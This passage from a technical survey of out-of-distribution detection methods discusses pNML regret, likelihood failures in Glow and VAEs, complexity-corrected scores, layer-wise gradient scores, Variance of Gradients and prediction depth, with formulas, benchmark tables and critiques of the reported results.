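At the other end of the range, the claimed weakness is real. Suppose a familiar but ambiguous image has $a = 0.01$ and the prediction $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, while a novel image has $a = 0.1$ and the prediction $(0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005)$. The regret is 0.005 for the familiar image and 0.001 for the novel one, even though the novel image has ten times the leverage. Differences of this size could affect detection, because in one of the paper's experiments, with a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best regret threshold for separating ID from OOD images was 0.0024.

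An example with two features of iris flowers shows the same effect. The regret was low in two areas with no training data because both were so far from the class boundary that one more flower would hardly have changed the prediction. This makes sense for a measure of whether extra data would change the prediction, but an OOD detector using regret would have accepted unfamiliar inputs.

Because $a$ can never exceed 1, the formula also limits the regret for two classes to $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. In a simulation in the paper, this regret approaches its theoretical maximum of $\log 2$, but the simulation extends $a$ beyond 6.

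### Results on 74 benchmarks

Bibas and colleagues tested the formula on 74 combinations of networks, training data and OOD data. Most of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and the rest on ImageNet-30, a set of thirty ImageNet classes. They report an improvement in nearly every combination, but many of these tests combined the regret with another detector or applied it to a network trained for another method. Only the comparison with the maximum softmax probability tests the regret by itself on an ordinary network.

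The next table averages their AUROC values over six OOD sets (SVHN, iSUN, and two versions each of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet) and leaves out images of pure noise. The Gram method compares relationships between an input's features in several layers with those in training images of the predicted class.

| Network and training data | Maximum softmax | pNML regret | ODIN | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.935 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
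| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.752 | 0.959 | 0.881 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.771 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.971 |

The regret did better than confidence in all four cases, but worse than the Gram method. Combining the two did slightly better than Gram alone, so the regret contained some information that the Gram method lacked. For example, AUROC rose from 0.914 to 0.945 for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with cropped LSUN images as the OOD data.

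For the CIFAR-100 networks, the regret's FPR95 averaged over the same six OOD sets was 21% with the DenseNet and 66% with ResNet-34. The difference in AUROC was smaller for the CIFAR-10 networks. The formula uses only the final features and probabilities, so it depends heavily on how a network arranges its features.

For a WideResNet that had already been trained to separate ID from OOD images by their energy, replacing the energy score with the regret raised AUROC in 12 of 16 cases, left the rounded value unchanged in two, and lowered it slightly in two. The largest gain was on resized Tiny ImageNet images with CIFAR-100 as the training data, where AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.870. On ImageNet-30, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the regret raised an 18-layer network's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 0.900 to 0.998.

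However, many of these tests are easy. CIFAR-10 images enlarged to the size of ImageNet photographs are blurry, and a detector may respond to the blur instead of the unfamiliar objects. The CIFAR tests also used the older resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, on which Lee and AlRegib's gradient detector had scored higher than on remade versions. None of the 74 combinations tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 or the reverse, so the results are weak evidence about near-OOD images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) made a broader comparison that included near-OOD images. In it, pNML was among the best scores for some fine-tuned vision transformers but not for convolutional networks.

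## Refitting and gradients in generative models

A generative model's loss needs no label, so researchers can compute it for a new image without choosing a substitute label. They can refit the model to the image or take the gradient of the image's log-likelihood. Both ideas became attractive once researchers saw how badly the likelihood can fail as an OOD score.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

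The standard example comes from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that computes exact densities. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389. Bits per dimension is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the 3,072 numbers in each image, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 numbers, the gap corresponds to a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher for the house numbers.

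The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was higher than that of CIFAR-10, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave handwritten digits the higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the SVHN house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

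A very simple model behaves the same way. Suppose each of the $D = 3{,}072$ numbers in a training image is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this exactly:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Training images have a squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$ of about 3,072. Low-contrast images with a variance of 0.25 have a squared length of about 768, so their log-likelihood is higher by 1,152, or 0.54 bits per dimension. If the model had trained on the low-contrast images instead, the high-contrast ones would have the lower likelihood, which matches the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For a restricted type of flow, the 2018 paper derives a similar explanation from the variance of the data and the curvature of the model's log-density.

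The simple model describes its training data correctly. The squared length of the images it generates has a standard deviation of only 78, so it would practically never produce a low-contrast image. Low-contrast images have high density under the model, but they occupy such a small region that it contains almost no probability. The typicality test, which some of the same researchers proposed later, therefore flags an image if its log-likelihood is unusually low or unusually high.

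### Correcting for complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) blamed the failure on how strongly an image's complexity affects its likelihood. Their CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single color and the lowest to random noise. In a controlled test, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single color, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

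To measure complexity, they compressed each image with a lossless format such as PNG and took the file size in bits per dimension, $L(x)$. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. The file size alone would therefore have detected OOD images about as well, or as badly, as the generative model. Their score subtracts it:

$$S_{\text{IC}}(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

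A high score means that the image is OOD. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and the compressor needs 5, while for a house number the model needs 2.4 and the compressor 3.2. The scores are −1.5 and −0.8, so the house number is rated more OOD even though its likelihood is higher. A compressor that uses few bits for an image in effect assigns it a high probability, so $S_{\text{IC}}$ compares the trained model with a general-purpose model of images.

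The table gives AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ generates an image one pixel at a time.

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
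| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the failure on SVHN but helps much less with photographs that resemble CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the images the model had trained on, and with Glow even new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 (last row). Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes from the model not having trained on those images. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 was barely distinguishable from CIFAR-10's test images.

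### Likelihood regret

The compressor is a fixed competitor that knows nothing about the model. As in pNML, the competitor can instead be the model itself after refitting. In the Gaussian example, suppose we refit the variance to a single image, and let $r = \lVert x \rVert^2 / D$. The log-likelihood then rises by

$$\tfrac{D}{2}\left(r - 1 - \log r\right)$$

This gain is close to zero for a training image, where $r$ is about 1, and 977 for a low-contrast image, where $r$ is 0.25. It therefore detects the out-of-distribution images that receive the highest likelihood. But as with pNML, the refitting has to be limited, because a model that could also learn a separate mean for every pixel would fit any image perfectly.

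Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found a suitable restriction in the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The decoder turns a short vector $z$, here of 100 numbers, into a probability distribution over images. The encoder does roughly the reverse: given an image, it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over the vectors that could have produced it. The exact likelihood requires averaging over every possible $z$, which would take too much computation, so training maximizes a lower bound:

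$$\mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right) \le \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights and $\phi$ for the encoder's. The first term rewards vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second penalizes a Gaussian that differs from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution of vectors assumed before seeing the image.

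The score takes three steps:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood using the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Hold the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's weights to raise the bound for this one image. This takes 100 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. A second version leaves the encoder alone and adjusts only the mean and variance it produced, for 300 steps.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again. The increase is the likelihood regret.

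Computing the regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as Xiao and colleagues needed to estimate a likelihood.

With the decoder fixed, however, the model's true likelihood for the image can't change. The gap between that likelihood and the bound is exactly the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true distribution of $z$ given the image:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \phi) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\right)$$

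A gain in the bound is therefore an equal reduction in this divergence. The regret measures how much worse the encoder's first guess was than the best guess it could reach. This fits the idea of effort well, because an encoder should guess worse on images unlike those it trained on, but despite the name, the likelihood itself does not change. In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate the likelihood with a tighter bound that averages over several samples of $z$. With enough samples, the estimates before and after refitting would approach the same true value and the regret would vanish, so the score relies on the estimate being imperfect.

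The second version probably also stops well short of the best guess. Adam rarely changes a number by more than the learning rate in one step. At the learning rate used, 0.0001, each mean can move by only about 0.03 over 300 steps, while the usual prior has a standard deviation of 1. The score is therefore closer to measuring the initial slope than the full gain.

### Results for likelihood regret

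Xiao and colleagues compared 5,000 ID images with up to 5,000 images from each OOD set. The table gives AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Regret, refitting the encoder | Regret, refitting mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
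| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Single-color images | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 | 0.922 |

For a VAE trained on clothing, refitting the encoder raised AUROC on handwritten digits from 0.201 to 0.988. Regret's main advantage is that it is the only score in the table that never falls clearly below 0.5. On SVHN, the test that motivated the method, subtracting PNG file size worked slightly better and required no refitting. On scenes and faces, regret was the best score but still weak. The tests left out CIFAR-100, which would have been harder.

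Xiao and colleagues attribute the complexity correction's failure on noise to the narrow range of VAE likelihoods. Noise and CIFAR-10 differ by 1.86 units per dimension for the VAE and by 5.33 for Glow, so for the VAE the difference in file size outweighs the difference in likelihood. But the average they list for noise under the VAE, 5.98 bits per dimension, is impossible, because each value in a noise image is drawn at random from 256 possibilities and no model can average fewer than 8 bits on such values. The number makes sense if it is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, since 5.98 nats equals 8.6 bits. If the correction subtracted file sizes in bits from likelihoods in nats, the mistake lowered the score of noise relative to CIFAR-10 by about 0.8 bits per dimension and could account for part of the failure.

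Their test with the datasets reversed is better evidence against the correction. For a VAE trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the correction had an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.924 for regret. With Glow, the correction's AUROC was 0.518. Plain likelihood had the highest AUROC for this VAE, at 0.982, because CIFAR-10 images are more complex than SVHN images.

### Why the decoder stays fixed

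When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder along with the encoder, AUROC for the CIFAR-10 model fell to 0.195 on SVHN and 0.002 on noise. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because the full VAE can adapt to any single image, OOD or not.

A more specific explanation fits the AUROCs on SVHN, scenes and faces, which were 0.195, 0.468 and 0.488 after refitting everything and 0.193, 0.494 and 0.465 for the plain likelihood. The full VAE may be able to bring almost any ordinary image up to about the same log-likelihood. The gain would then be that level minus the image's current log-likelihood, so ranking images by gain would be the same as ranking them by low likelihood and would fail in the same way. Noise is the exception because it is hard to learn. Its likelihood starts very low, but a short refitting can't raise it much, so the gain is small and the noise appears familiar.

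When the decoder stays fixed, the 100 numbers between encoder and decoder prevent this, because refitting can only improve the choice of $z$. Refitting the encoder restricts that choice further, which Xiao and colleagues suggest is why it worked slightly better than adjusting the mean and variance directly. A larger network weakens the restriction a little. On SVHN, AUROC was 0.868 for a VAE with a quarter as many channels per layer and 0.790 for one with four times as many. The large VAE had overfitted its training images, which would also raise the regret of ordinary test images.

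### Gradients of the log-likelihood

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) use the gradient $g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ without refitting the network. They start from leverage in linear regression, which is high for outliers. If training has brought a network close to an optimum, they expect another step on a familiar image to change the weights little and a step on an unfamiliar image to change them a lot.

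At an optimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but individual gradients can be large as long as they cancel. One can still expect an unfamiliar image's gradient to lie outside the normal spread.

The Gaussian example shows how this could help where likelihood fails. If the model's standard deviation $\sigma$ is adjustable, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\log \sigma$, at $\sigma = 1$, is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - D$. This is typically within about 78 of zero for training images, but about −2,304 for the low-contrast images. The low-contrast images have a higher likelihood than the training images, but they would pull the model strongly towards a smaller variance. With a single parameter, the gradient gives the same information as the typicality test, because both depend only on how far $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is from $D = 3{,}072$. A network with millions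 of weights has many other derivatives, which can differ between two images with the same likelihood.

Gradients, unlike likelihoods, also do not depend on how a file stores the image. Converting an image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value stretches the space of possible images by different amounts in different places, and the density changes to compensate. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, Dauncey and colleagues found that this changed the likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, a spread larger than the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The conversion adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not involve the model's weights, so the gradient with respect to them stays the same.

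### From the Fisher metric to a score for each layer

The plain length of $g(x)$ gives the most influence to weights whose derivatives are always large. The Fisher information metric instead measures the gradient relative to its normal variation:

$$\lVert g(x) \rVert_F^2 = g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[g(y)\, g(y)^\top\right]$$

The average is over images $y$ that the model generates, whereas a classifier's Fisher matrix averages over labels for one input. In the Gaussian example, $F$ is the single number $2D = 6{,}144$. A low-contrast image then has a value of $2304^2 / 6144 = 864$, compared with an average of 1 for images from the model.

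For the Glow model, which had about 44 million weights, storing $F$ would take 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and replace its part of $F$ with a multiple of the identity matrix. The metric for layer $j$ then reduces to the squared length of that layer's gradient, up to a constant factor. They justify this by showing that diagonal entries of $F$ were on average about five times as large as the others. This is weak support for a large layer, because with 1,000 weights, each diagonal entry shares its row with 999 others, which together can easily outweigh it.

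The procedure is then:

1. For each layer $j$, compute the squared gradient length $f_j(x) = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x) \rVert^2$.
2. Do this for a set of ID images held out of training, and record the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of $\log f_j$.
3. Treat each $\log f_j$ as an independent Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the negative log-density of a new image is

$$S(x) = \sum_j \frac{\left(\log f_j(x) - m_j\right)^2}{2 s_j^2}$$

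The unknown constant factors drop out here, because multiplying $f_j$ by a constant shifts $\log f_j$ and $m_j$ equally.

Gradient lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so the layers need separate treatment. Suppose $\log f_j$ has a mean of 10 in one layer and −4 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. A new image has values of 10.2 and −2. The second layer contributes only about 0.0005% of the total squared length, so the total looks normal. The first layer contributes 0.08 to $S$ and the second contributes 8, so the image stands out. However, neighboring layers are strongly correlated, and $S$ counts their shared information more than once.

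Because of the square in the formula, an image with unusually short gradients can score as high as one with unusually long gradients. The method was motivated by the argument that OOD images should have long gradients, but the score flags any unusual pattern of lengths, so its successes don't confirm that argument.

### Results on flows, diffusion models and VAEs

Dauncey and colleagues trained each model on one of five datasets and tested it on the other four. The datasets were SVHN, CelebA faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Besides Glow, they used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Computing the full likelihood bound for their diffusion model takes 1,000 steps and about a minute per image, so they used only the part for the final step, which needs one pass through the network.

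The table shows their AUROC values averaged over the 20 pairs of datasets, for single images and for batches of five images from the same dataset.

| Model | Typicality, single | Gradients, single | Typicality, five | Gradients, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Diffusion | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.813 | 0.879 |

For single images, gradients beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs with Glow but on only 10 with diffusion models. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, gradients scored 0.875 against typicality's 0.860 for Glow, and 0.557 against 0.901 for the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers than the diffusion model (1,353 compared with 276) and so more gradient lengths to combine. Neither method worked with VAEs, whose generated images were poor. Their averages for single images were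 0.542 for gradients and 0.500 for typicality.

The method also did badly when the training data were varied. For the Glow model trained on ImageNet32, AUROC was 0.438 on CIFAR-10 and 0.300 on faces. Dauncey and colleagues reply that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32, so a detector should not be expected to find one. That would explain a value near 0.5, but not why the detector usually scored faces as more normal than ImageNet32 images.

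Batches help because the method adds the five gradients before measuring their length. For $B$ independent images whose gradients have mean $\bar g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{b=1}^{B} g(x_b) \Big\rVert^2 = B \operatorname{tr} \Sigma_g + B^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

Gradients of ID images average to about zero, so mainly the first term grows. If OOD images all push the weights in a similar direction, the second term grows faster and soon dominates. The method needs several OOD images from the same source at once, so it is better suited to detecting that someone has moved a camera to a new location than to detecting a single strange object in a stream of ordinary pictures.

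How layers are combined can matter as much as the gradients themselves. When Dauncey and colleagues replaced the joint density with Fisher's method, which combines a separate significance test for each layer, the average for Glow on single images fell from 0.852 to 0.790. The result for traffic signs with the ImageNet32 model fell from 0.997 to 0.448. They did not compare their score directly with two similar methods that approximate the Fisher matrix in more detail, and they do not claim to outperform them. In a small comparison that combined layers differently, with clothing as the training data and digits as the OOD data, gradients had an AUROC of 0.819 for Glow, well below the 0.998 that Serrà and colleagues had reported for the complexity correction.

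### Models that have not finished training

If familiar images have small gradients because training has reached an optimum, the score should work best on a fully trained model. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) tested this in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* by applying the same layer-wise score to Glow at different stages of training. The table shows AUROC for single images with color datasets, for which full training took 250 epochs.

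| Training data | OOD data | Epoch | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 100 | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Models trained on SVHN did better early on, and those trained on CelebA were about equally good at both stages. The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Montazeran and Köthe observed that scores for ID and OOD images moved further apart during training on ImageNet32 but began to overlap during training on SVHN. They think the score responds mainly to colors and textures, which a model learns early.

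The advantage of stopping early is probably smaller than the table suggests. Montazeran and Köthe saved the model at about ten points and report a different one for each training set, so the table compares a selected checkpoint with a fixed one. Someone without OOD examples would not know which checkpoint to choose. Montazeran and Köthe also show theoretically that when the two distributions overlap, a model that differs from the true ID distribution in the right way can separate them better than a perfect model could, but they do not show that a partly trained model differs in that way.

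Some of Montazeran and Köthe's results also conflict with the earlier ones. For Glow models fully trained on ImageNet32, they report an AUROC of 0.9996 for single CIFAR-10 images and 0.9998 for faces, while Dauncey and colleagues report 0.438 and 0.300 with what is meant to be the same score. Montazeran and Köthe don't explain the difference. Image preparation could be a cause, since Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the resizing algorithm can change results greatly, but the difference is so large that it is hard to trust either set of numbers for ImageNet32.

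The SVHN results are more informative about why the score works. After one epoch of training, the score detected batches of five images from each of the other four datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.9998. A model at that stage is usually still far from an optimum, so its gradients on ID images need not be small. The score can still work because it compares the length of each layer's gradient with the lengths that ID images produce at the same point in training. It can therefore succeed by picking up differences in color and texture, even if ID images are no easier to learn.

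## Difficulty measured over the course of training

Montazeran and Köthe stopped training early and scored images with the partly trained model. Other researchers compare a network's responses to an image at several points in training, measuring how late its answer settles or how much its response keeps changing. The image does not have to be in the training data, because a new image can be run through copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints.

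Researchers designed most of these measures to find problematic examples in a labeled training set, such as mislabeled images. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) listed 18 measures of difficulty and found quantitative tests on out-of-distribution inputs for only two, one of which was Variance of Gradients (VoG).

### Variance of Gradients

In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker track the gradient with respect to an image's pixels across training checkpoints. At a single checkpoint, this gradient shows which pixels affect the prediction, and computing it doesn't change the network. But if the gradient differs from one checkpoint to the next, training is still changing how the network uses the image, which is an indirect sign of effort.

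The score takes four steps:

1. Choose a class $c$. This is the true label or, for an image without one, the class that the network predicts.
2. At each of $K$ checkpoints, compute the derivative of the logit $f_c$ with respect to every pixel, and average over the color channels. Call the result $G_{t,i}$ for pixel $i$ at checkpoint $t$.
3. For each of the $N$ pixels, measure how much this derivative varies around its mean $\bar G_i$ over the checkpoints, and average over the pixels:

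$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(G_{t,i} - \bar G_i\right)^2}$$

4. Subtract the mean of $V$ for images of class $c$ and divide by its standard deviation.

Despite the name, $V$ is an average of standard deviations. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 at three checkpoints contributes 0 to this average, even if it is important to the prediction. A pixel with derivatives of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 0.33. If every pixel of an image contributed 0.33, and the $V$ values for its class had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the image would have a VoG of 2.

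A confident prediction shrinks the parameter gradient of the loss when the predicted class is used as the label. It does not automatically shrink the gradient used here, which is that of a logit. The last step still depends on the predicted class, so if the network mistakes a pizza for a cat, the score compares the pizza with cats.

For CIFAR images, Agarwal and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 350 epochs and computed the gradients every 10 epochs. For ImageNet, they saved 32 checkpoints but found that the last three alone gave nearly the same ranking as all 32. The stage of training matters more than the number of checkpoints. Images with a high VoG had the highest error rates when VoG was computed from the last three epochs, but the lowest when it was computed from the first three. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that easy images dominate the early updates and hard images dominate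 the later ones.

In a small experiment with a classifier of points from two clusters, the points nearest the boundary between the classes had the highest VoG. An unfamiliar input far from any boundary might therefore have a low VoG.

In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave 20% of the training images shuffled labels and trained the network until it had memorized them all. On CIFAR-10, VoG averaged 0.85 for images with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the rest, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.54, according to the appendix of the preprint, *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020). The difference is statistically significant, but with 50,000 images even a small difference would be, and the two groups overlap heavily. If both were Gaussian, the AUROC for telling them apart would be only about 0.60.

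### VoG as an OOD score

For their main OOD test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits and tested it on MNIST-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to the digits. VoG had an average AUROC of 0.854, the third best of ten methods. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, had 0.899, and a variant that adds adversarial training had 0.959. VoG's AUROC varied less across corruptions than the plain autoencoder's, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.19. However, Zhang and colleagues would count these images as ID, because the corruptions don't change which digit an image shows.

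The preprint's appendix has a more relevant test, in which the networks are trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images come from other sources. The table gives AUROC for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and VoG.

| OOD data | WideResNet, MSP | WideResNet, VoG | ResNet-18, MSP | ResNet-18, VoG | DenseNet, MSP | DenseNet, VoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
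| Gaussian noise | 0.781 | 0.882 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.958 | 0.882 |
| iSUN | 0.878 | 0.933 | 0.855 | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.884 | 0.928 | 0.847 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.904 | 0.935 | 0.843 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.930 |

VoG did better than confidence in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and its average lead across all 15 was 2.6 points. Most of that lead comes from the WideResNet, where confidence worked badly. On the DenseNet, VoG was slightly worse than confidence on average. The most encouraging result is on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, where VoG beat confidence on all three networks. A gradient detector like Lee and AlRegib's had failed to beat confidence on that set, even after training on CIFAR-100 examples. But VoG's lead on the ResNet-18 was under one point, and the appendix doesn't compare VoG with any stronger baseline on these networks.

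It is also unclear whether a high or a low VoG should indicate an OOD image. If OOD images are hard, their VoG should be high. But when Agarwal and colleagues describe a metric that treats OOD images as the positive class, they multiply VoG by −1, which taken literally means that a low VoG indicates an OOD image. This may be a slip in the text, but anyone using the method would have to check the direction with OOD examples.

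VoG barely helped identify images from ImageNet-O, a dataset of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, selected because networks confidently misclassify them. Of these images, 30% fell in the quarter with the highest VoG and 24% in the quarter with the lowest. An uninformative score would put 25% in each.

### Prediction depth

Another way to estimate difficulty is to find the layer at which a finished network's prediction settles. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) did this with nearest-neighbor probes in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They recorded the representations of all the training images at the input and after each of a series of layers. For a new image, the probe at a given layer finds the 30 training images with the most similar representations there and returns their most common label.

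The prediction depth is the first layer from which every probe returns the network's final answer. Suppose the network classifies an image as a cat, and the probes return deer, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, starting with the input as layer 0. The prediction depth is 3. The "cat" at layer 1 does not count because the probe at layer 2 returns "dog".

Baldock and colleagues compared prediction depth with learning speed, which they defined as the training step after which the network's prediction for an image no longer changes. They trained 250 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, holding out a random tenth of the data each time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, held-out images with greater prediction depth were learned later on average. A finished network therefore contains some information about the order in which it learned, even without saved checkpoints.

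A similar parallel appeared in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Early in training, the network assigned the mislabeled images to their original classes, and it learned the random labels only later. The probes showed the same sequence across layers, with early layers predicting the original classes and late layers predicting the random labels.

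Predictions that settled in earlier layers were also more often correct, and separately trained networks agreed on them more often. For CIFAR-10 test images, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. Depth therefore measures some of the same thing as a confidence score. About half the variation in one is still unexplained by the other, so depth could add information, but Baldock and colleagues did not test whether it helps to detect OOD images. They mention an earlier method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, that uses the labels of neighbors in every layer for this purpose.

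The depth also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues trained networks to distinguish horses from deer, then switched to a loss that does not reward confidence and to very small training steps, each computed on all the data. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the classes separated clearly only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the smaller margins may not be the only reason the classes separated later.

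### Difficulty with and without the label

An image's prediction depth can differ greatly depending on whether the network trained on it. In CIFAR-10, the network often confused birds flying against a blue sky with airplanes. When Baldock and colleagues held such images out of training, the prediction "airplane" settled in an early layer, but when they included them with the label "bird", the prediction settled in a late layer because the images had little in common with other birds.

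Only the first of these depths can be computed for a new input, because the second needs the true label and another training run. The prediction for a pizza that looks enough like a cat could settle early on "cat", just as the predictions for the birds settled on "airplane", and the pizza would then count as easy by prediction depth.

Other images, such as those of ostriches, were hard for the network only when it had not seen their labels. For the 100 images that best fit this description, the finished network was right only 25% of the time, but the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This supports the idea that earlier layers can retain useful information that the final output lacks. However, Baldock and colleagues used the depths from training to pick out these images, so a detector could not identify them in the same way.

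### Learning speed when the training data contain outliers

Some methods for unsupervised outlier detection use learning speed more directly. Their training data are unlabeled and already contain the outliers they are meant to find. ODIM introduced the idea of scoring each example by its loss early in training, and GradStop, ALTBI and IMBoost developed it further. All four rely on the inlier-memorization effect, which is the tendency of networks to fit normal examples, or inliers, before outliers.

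A simple model shows why this happens and does not last. Suppose 95 inliers depend on one weight, a single outlier depends on another, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The inliers' gradients all point in the same direction, so they add up. With a learning rate of 0.005, each step multiplies the inliers' error by $1 - 95 \times 0.005 = 0.525$ and the outlier's by 0.995. After five steps, the inliers' error is 4% of its starting value and the outlier's is 98%. After a thousand steps, the outlier's error is also below 1%, and the two are hard to tell apart by their loss.

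In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove a version of this for an autoencoder with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the encoder. They assume the inliers form clusters, with each inlier within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its cluster's center and the two closest centers a distance $\delta$ apart. An outlier is well separated if its displacement is greater than $\delta + 2\varepsilon$. Under some further conditions, there is a period of training during which every inlier has a smaller reconstruction error than every well-separated outlier.

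This period is longer when the clusters are compact, are similar in size and contain few outliers. It is also longer when the initial weights already reconstruct the cluster centers fairly well. A larger distance $\delta$ between clusters lengthens the period too, but outliers must then be farther away for this to apply to them. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, raising $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the required displacement from 0.3 to 0.6. A small cluster of normal examples can be mistaken for outliers because the network learns it late.

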